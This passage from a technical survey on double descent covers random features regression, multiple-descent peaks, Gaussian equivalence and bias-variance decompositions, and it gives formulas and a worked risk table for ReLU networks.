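This is the first of these models in which the error keeps falling as features are added past the threshold, throughout γ > 1. Practitioners often see the same pattern when they enlarge neural networks. Below the threshold, the lowest total error is 0.18, with about 190 features.

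The reason is that noise in the features acts as a ridge penalty. Let Z be the matrix of hidden variables, W the matrix with rows w_j, and U the matrix of feature noise, so that X = ZWᵀ + U. Since WᵀW = (p/d)I,

XXᵀ = (p/d)ZZᵀ + UUᵀ + cross terms.

Each diagonal entry of UUᵀ is a sum of p squares and is close to p. The off-diagonal entries are sums of p products with random signs, so they are only of order √p, and the cross terms are also small by comparison. For very large p, then,

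XXᵀ ≈ (p/d)ZZᵀ + pI = (p/d)(ZZᵀ + dI).

The minimum-norm prediction at a new point is x₀Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y. In this approximation x₀Xᵀ is (p/d)z₀Zᵀ, and the factors p/d cancel, which leaves

z₀Zᵀ(ZZᵀ + dI)⁻¹y.

This is ridge regression on the hidden variables, with penalty d. If those variables were observed, the best penalty would be dσ_ξ²/‖θ‖², by the rule for isotropic features. So whenever the response noise σ_ξ² is smaller than ‖θ‖², the feature noise already penalises the fit too much, and any further penalty makes it worse. Hastie and colleagues find this for σ_ξ = 0.1 and ‖θ‖ = 1, where the best λ at large γ is zero. In the table, the error from fitting levels off near 0.0026 rather than zero because of this excess penalty. The best λ can also be negative, since a negative λ would cancel part of the excess.

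### More than one peak

All these curves have a single peak at p = n, but the features can be chosen to produce more peaks. *Multiple Descent* (2020) gives an exact construction for unpenalised linear regression, where the distribution chosen for each new feature determines whether the risk rises or falls. Researchers have recently studied when extra peaks appear in data that were not designed to produce them.

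Some samples can carry no information about some directions. The main example in *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) has two groups of n/2 samples. A block of 45 percent of the directions varies only in group 1, another block varies only in group 2, and 10 percent of the directions vary in both. The remaining directions never vary, and they make up 35 percent of the total if the group 2 block also has 10 percent.

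While the model is small, the samples in group 2 determine the coefficients for all directions observed in that group, including the shared ones. The n/2 samples in group 1 then determine the coefficients for the directions observed only in group 1. There are n/2 of these directions when 0.45p = n/2, so there is a peak at γ = 10/9. Group 2 has its own threshold at γ = 2.5, when the 20 percent of directions observed in it number n/2. There is no peak at γ = 1. In simulations by Huang and colleagues, the peaks occurred where the rule predicted, even with heavy-tailed features that their theorem does not cover.

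They also saw two peaks with gene-expression data. They pooled 9,920 real profiles from The Cancer Genome Atlas with 9,920 profiles from a generative network, whose output varies in at most 1,024 directions. The features were realistic, but the responses came from a linear formula.

Huang and colleagues conjecture that the risk diverges only at γ = 1 if every sample varies in every direction, with variances bounded away from zero. In a simulation with three groups of 50 samples, whose covariances were oriented differently, the only peak was at γ = 1.

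In *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data*, Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob (2026) pool n₁ samples from one source with n₂ samples from another whose covariance is ε times as large, and fit a linear model to p random weighted sums of the inputs. There are more inputs than samples. The responses have no noise, but the signal that the p sums miss acts as noise. The risk still diverges at p = n₁ + n₂, but as ε approaches zero, a second peak appears near p = n₁, where the model has just enough coefficients to fit the large-scale samples and the small-scale samples barely constrain it.

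This extra peak grows in proportion to 1/√ε as ε shrinks, but it stays finite for any fixed ε, which is consistent with the conjecture. Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob prove that K sources of widely separated scales produce K peaks, at n₁, n₁ + n₂ and so on. Their experiments on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 images also showed the extra peaks.

Unequal variances can also remove peaks. Kernel ridge regression is ridge regression on a very large, often infinite, set of features defined by a similarity function between inputs. Its error can peak whenever the number of samples is near a whole-number power of the input dimension. According to *Learning between the peaks* (2026), these peaks flatten towards zero as the input variances become strongly unequal. Unequal variances can therefore add peaks when they fall into a few separate groups and remove them when they decline smoothly.

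### From limits to actual data sets

An analyst with 1,000 samples and 50 features cannot tell whether p is "fixed" or "growing in proportion to n". The general formula of Hastie and colleagues applies at finite n and p, but their guarantee requires p/n to stay within fixed bounds and allows an error of order n^(−1/7). At n = 1,000, n^(−1/7) is still 0.37, so the guarantee is of little use when the risk itself is small.

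Cheng and Montanari remove both limits. They prove that the formulas with τ approximate the bias and the variance each with small relative error, under conditions on the features and the spectrum that allow p to be far larger than n or even infinite. *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression* (2024) gives similar guarantees for kernel methods.

This accuracy matters for benign overfitting, where a fit reproduces every noisy response and still predicts well. For example, with 100 samples, 5 features with variance 99 that carry all the signal, and 9,500 useless features with variance 0.01, the formulas give a risk of about 0.062σ² plus 0.01 percent of the null risk. Ordinary regression on the 5 useful features alone would have a risk of 0.053σ², so the interpolating fit is nearly as good. The useless features act like the feature noise in the latent-space model. Their combined variance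 of 95 penalises the useful coefficients slightly, and their many tiny coefficients absorb the noise in the responses.

Real features are not Gaussian, so the formulas need testing. *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (2026) compares a formula of this type with ridge regression on the principal components of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. Across 100 training draws, the formula reproduced the main shape of the curve, including the peak near p = n and how it moves with n. The errors were slightly larger than for Gaussian features with the same spectrum, especially when the penalty was weak. The responses again came from a linear model, so the comparison tests the assumptions about the features but not those about the signal.

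*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) reports the same peak near p = n on synthetic and real data, and a small ridge penalty removed it in both.

*Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (2025) goes furthest, because it uses real labels. Its method predicts how the error of kernel ridge regression falls with more data on CIFAR-5m, SVHN and ImageNet images, using the covariance of the images and a decomposition of the labels into polynomials of the image data. The covariance corresponds to H, which describes how much the data vary in each direction, and the decomposition corresponds to G, which describes how much of the signal lies in each direction. Estimating the decomposition still requires the labels.

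## Random nonlinear features, and what training them would change

In the latent-space model, each feature is a noisy measurement of a few hidden variables. A neural network with random first-layer weights produces nearly the same kind of feature without adding noise. Mei and Montanari (2020) calculated the limiting risk of such a network in *The generalization error of random features regression*. The risk curve shows the full double descent pattern, including a lowest point far beyond the interpolation threshold.

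### A network with a frozen first layer

Each input x is a random point on the sphere of radius √d in d dimensions. The network has p hidden units and computes

f(x) = a₁φ(w₁·x) + … + a_pφ(w_p·x).

Here φ is a fixed nonlinear function called the activation, commonly ReLU, φ(t) = max(t, 0). Each w_j is a fixed random vector of length 1. Training sets only the output weights a_j, so this random features model is a linear regression on the p features φ(w_j·x). Mei and Montanari fit it by ridge regression, adding λ(p/d)‖a‖² to the mean squared training error.

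The responses follow y = β·x + h(x) + ε, where ‖β‖² = r², the noise ε has variance σ², and h is a random function with no linear part and variance F². The numbers n, p and d grow together with ψ₁ = p/d and ψ₂ = n/d fixed, so γ = ψ₁/ψ₂. The response depends only on the d inputs, so the network can grow without changing the problem, whereas adding a feature in the isotropic models meant adding an input variable.

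### Nonlinearity that behaves like noise

Because x has length √d, each w_j·x is close to a standard Gaussian variable G. We can therefore split the activation into a constant, a linear part and a remainder:

φ(t) = μ₀ + μ₁t + remainder, with μ₀ = E[φ(G)] and μ₁ = E[Gφ(G)].

The remainder has mean square μ⋆² = E[φ(G)²] − μ₀² − μ₁² and is uncorrelated with the linear part. For ReLU, μ₁ is 0.5 and μ⋆ is about 0.30.

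The remainders of two different features are almost uncorrelated as well. Their correlation is a sum of powers of w_i·w_j, starting with the square. Two random directions in d dimensions have w_i·w_j of order 1/√d, so the correlation is only of order 1/d. This suggests replacing each feature with

μ₀ + μ₁ w_j·x + μ⋆g_j,

where the g_j are independent standard Gaussians. Mei and Montanari prove that ridge regression has the same limiting risk with either set of features. This is an example of Gaussian equivalence, in which nonlinear features can be exchanged for Gaussian ones with the same means and covariances.

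The result is surprising because the remainders are not random once x is known. If φ is quadratic, the first 2d features determine all the others. Hastie and colleagues proved an early case of this result for activations with μ₀ = μ₁ = 0, such as a suitably shifted and scaled |t|. The features then have almost no correlation, and the limiting risk equals that of isotropic features. Their simulations with 200 samples and between 100 and 400 inputs were consistent with the risk depending only on p/n, not on d/n.

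### How two equations determine the risk

For the full model, the limiting risk is

r²·B + (σ² + F²)·V + F².

B is the share of the linear signal that the fit gets wrong, and V is the factor by which the fit multiplies noise. The nonlinear function h adds F² to the error because the model cannot learn it, and it also disturbs the fit as if it were noise. Using 300 samples and 100 inputs, Mei and Montanari compared a noisy target, x₁ plus noise of variance 0.5, with two noiseless targets, x₁ + (x₁² − 1)/2 and x₁ + x₁x₂/√2. The theory predicts the same error for all three when the error includes the noise in new responses, and the simulated errors were very close.

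B and V depend on the activation only through ζ = μ₁/μ⋆ and the rescaled penalty λ/μ⋆². To find them, we solve two coupled equations for positive numbers ν₁ and ν₂. With q = ν₁ν₂ and s = √(ψ₁ψ₂λ)/μ⋆, the equations are

- sν₁ + q + ζ²q/(1 + ζ²q) = p/d
- sν₂ + q + ζ²q/(1 + ζ²q) = n/d

They come from random matrix theory, by removing one feature or one sample at a time and tracking how the inverse of a large matrix changes. B and V are then ratios of polynomials in q. As λ goes to 0, so does s, and the equations reduce to

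q + ζ²q/(1 + ζ²q) = the smaller of p/d and n/d.

The right-hand side stops growing with p at the interpolation threshold. For a very wide network, the equation becomes the earlier one for τ, in which the retained fractions add up to the number of samples. With ReLU and n = 10d, the fit keeps 96 percent of the signal in each of the d linear directions. These directions therefore use 0.96 of the 10 samples per input dimension, and the remainders use the other 9.04.

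### The whole curve in one model

The following values are for ReLU with n = 10d, no penalty, a linear target with r² = 1 and a signal-to-noise ratio of 5:

| γ = p/n | Signal term | Noise term | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.43 | 1.80 | 2.23 |
| 1.1 | 0.39 | 2.02 | 2.41 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.220 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.043 | 0.049 |
| 100 | 0.0020 | 0.0224 | 0.024 |
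| no limit | 0.0016 | 0.0204 | 0.022 |

The signal term also diverges at γ = 1, so there is a peak even without noise. Below the threshold, the reason is the same as in the misspecified model. Let A be the share of the linear signal that no combination of the p features can reproduce, because every feature also contains a remainder. It solves

ζ²A² + (1 − ζ² + ζ²p/d)A = 1,

and the polynomials reduce to B = A/(1 − γ) and V = γ/(1 − γ). With p = 10d, A is still 0.039. The fit treats this missing signal as noise and amplifies it without limit as p approaches n.

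Past the threshold, the formulas for this example become

- B = 0.00165 (γ + 22.5)/(γ − 1)
- V = 0.102 (γ + 8.8)/(γ − 1)

The bias and variance both fall for every γ > 1, and Mei and Montanari prove the same for every n/d and every activation with nonzero μ₁ and μ⋆. The bias falls here, unlike in the isotropic model, because each new feature is another function of the same d inputs and helps recover the signal. The risk drops below its earlier minimum of 0.29 once γ exceeds about 1.9 and keeps falling towards 0.022.

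Mei and Montanari present this as the first natural solvable model in which the best predictions require far more parameters than samples. That is true among random features models, but in this example linear regression on the d raw inputs, with a tenth as many coefficients as samples, does at least as well as an extremely wide network. Ordinary least squares has risk 0.0222, and the best ridge penalty lowers it to 0.0217. The example therefore explains why widening a random features network helps, but it gives no reason to use one instead of linear regression.

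A tuned penalty removes the peak in this model too. When Mei and Montanari chose the best penalty λ at each width, the risk they calculated fell steadily as the network grew. In their theorem, they hold λ fixed while the dimensions grow and only then let it go to zero. They conjecture that fitting with no penalty from the start gives the same limit.

### When no penalty is best

For a very wide network, the remainders act like a ridge penalty on the d inputs, as feature noise does in the latent-space model. The size of this built-in penalty is dμ⋆²/μ₁², or d/ζ². The best ridge penalty for d isotropic inputs is d/ρ, where

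ρ = r²/(σ² + F²)

is the signal-to-noise ratio with the nonlinear part counted as noise. Any additional penalty therefore hurts if ρ is greater than ζ².

Mei and Montanari give the critical ratio as

ρ⋆ = (ω₀² − ω₀)/((1 − ψ₂)ω₀ + ψ₂),

where ω₀ is the negative root of ω² + (ψ₂ζ² − ζ² − 1)ω − ψ₂ζ² = 0. This appears to depend on n/d, but substituting the quadratic equation into the numerator gives ρ⋆ = ζ² for every n/d. For ReLU it is π/(π − 2), or about 2.75. Below the critical ratio, the best explicit penalty is

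λ⋆/μ⋆² = (ζ²/ρ − 1)/ψ₂.

Their formal statement prints the two inequalities the wrong way round, but their discussion and plots agree with the rule given here.

The benefit of tuning the penalty depends on the amount of data. With ρ = 1, tuning lowers the risk of a very wide ReLU network from 0.73 to 0.62 when n = d, but only from 0.103 to 0.099 when n = 10d.

*Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (Meyer, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) studies a model whose features come from an untrained quantum circuit. Measurement noise regularises the fit, acting as a similar built-in penalty.

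### Which randomness causes the peak

Mei and Montanari call B the bias, but they average only over the label noise. Their bias is therefore all the error that label noise does not cause, including errors that would change with a new draw of the first-layer weights or the training inputs. Bias usually means the error that remains after averaging the predictions over all sources of randomness.

Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, separate these sources. Let P stand for the random weights and D for the training data. They split the variance of the predictions into

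- V_P, the variance that remains across weights after averaging over the data
- V_D, the variance that remains across data sets after averaging over the weights
- V_PD, the rest of the variance, which depends on the combination of weights and data

They then split D into the inputs and the label noise in the same way. The true bias stays finite at the threshold and falls steadily with width. The divergence comes entirely from interactions between the weights and the inputs, with or without label noise. Label noise makes the peak worse, but the peak occurs without it.

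This fits the formulas above. With unlimited width, the built-in penalty prevents a peak, and with unlimited data, the risk is the missing share A. A peak therefore requires both the features and the samples to be limited. Adlam and Pennington show that the divergence can be removed by averaging the predictions of many networks with different random weights, or by averaging over many training samples.

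Earlier attempts to divide the variance among its sources gave conflicting answers because they had to take the sources in some order. One order attributes the peak to the random weights and the other to sampling, although the total variance is the same. Adlam and Pennington prove that their decomposition is the only one that treats the sources symmetrically and stays consistent when some of them are averaged out. *Bias-variance decomposition of overparameterized regression with random linear features* (2022) also uses the standard definition of bias, for the simpler case of a linear activation.

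### Learning more than a linear function

In the proportional limit, the model cannot learn the nonlinear part of the target, however large the ratio of features to inputs. *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime* (2024) calculates the risk when p grows like d^κ₁ and n like d^κ₂. The model then learns the polynomial part of the target up to the degree given by the smaller exponent, rounded down. For inputs with 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, learning quadratic functions would take on the order of 600,000 features and as many samples, and learning cubic functions would take about 480 million of each. Real images vary much more in some directions than others, so these numbers may not apply to them.

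Gaussian equivalence can also fail at these larger sizes. In *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025) study n and p of order d² with a target that depends on only a few directions of the input. If the target is a quadratic function of one direction, the fitted function contains a multiple of G² − 1, which has a skewed distribution. The equivalent Gaussian model replaces this term with a Gaussian one of the same variance, which is symmetric. Squared error depends only on means and covariances, so the Gaussian prediction remains correct if both training and testing use squared error. It fails if either uses another loss, such as the misclassification rate. Wen and colleagues restore the correct limit by keeping a few non-Gaussian components and treating the rest as Gaussian.

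Recent work on scaling laws, which describe error as a power of the number of samples or parameters, mostly assumes that the variances of the fixed features decline as a power law. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) train one random features model, the student, on labels produced by another, the teacher. The student's error can fall faster than the teacher's if the teacher is poorly tuned, but not if the teacher is optimally tuned.

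*Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features* (Sous and Winer, 2026) considers inputs whose later coordinates are rarely nonzero. If coordinate j is nonzero with probability 1/j², for example, only about 180 coordinates are nonzero in at least one of 10,000 samples. For such inputs, the error falls at different rates on the two sides of the interpolation threshold, with a peak between them. *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* (Kramp, Lindner and Helias, 2026) follows the error during training and calculates the effect of stopping early.

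### Training the first layer

A single training step on the first layer changes what the network can learn. *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step* (2024) takes one large gradient step on the first-layer weights and then fits the output weights. The step adds a shared component to the first-layer weights in the direction of the gradient. With n, p and d still in proportion, the network can now fit nonlinear functions along that direction, whereas the untrained features allow only linear ones. The calculation was partly heuristic, and *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features* (2024) proved the result for Gaussian inputs.

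Exact results for full training exist when the activation is quadratic. A network that adds up the squares (w_j·x)² computes xᵀSx, where S is the sum of the matrices w_jw_jᵀ. Penalising the squared weights penalises the trace of S, the sum of its eigenvalues, whereas ridge regression on fixed quadratic features penalises the sum of the squared eigenvalues.

Suppose one matrix S has a single eigenvalue of 1 and another has 100 eigenvalues of 0.1. The ridge regression penalty is 1 for both, but the trained network's penalty is 1 for the first and 10 for the second. Training the first layer therefore favours functions that depend on few directions, even though the penalty on the weights is still a sum of squares. In *The Nuclear Route*, Erba, Troiani and colleagues (2025) use this equivalence to calculate the training and test errors at the global minimum of the regularised loss. They find that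 the number of hidden units in the target function governs when the network can learn it. Their calculation does not address whether gradient descent reaches that minimum.

Theory for other trained networks is also becoming more exact. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) derives limiting formulas for the bias, variance and total error of an estimator that learns features. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) finds one regime where noise dominates and the network overfits badly, and another where the error is almost zero.
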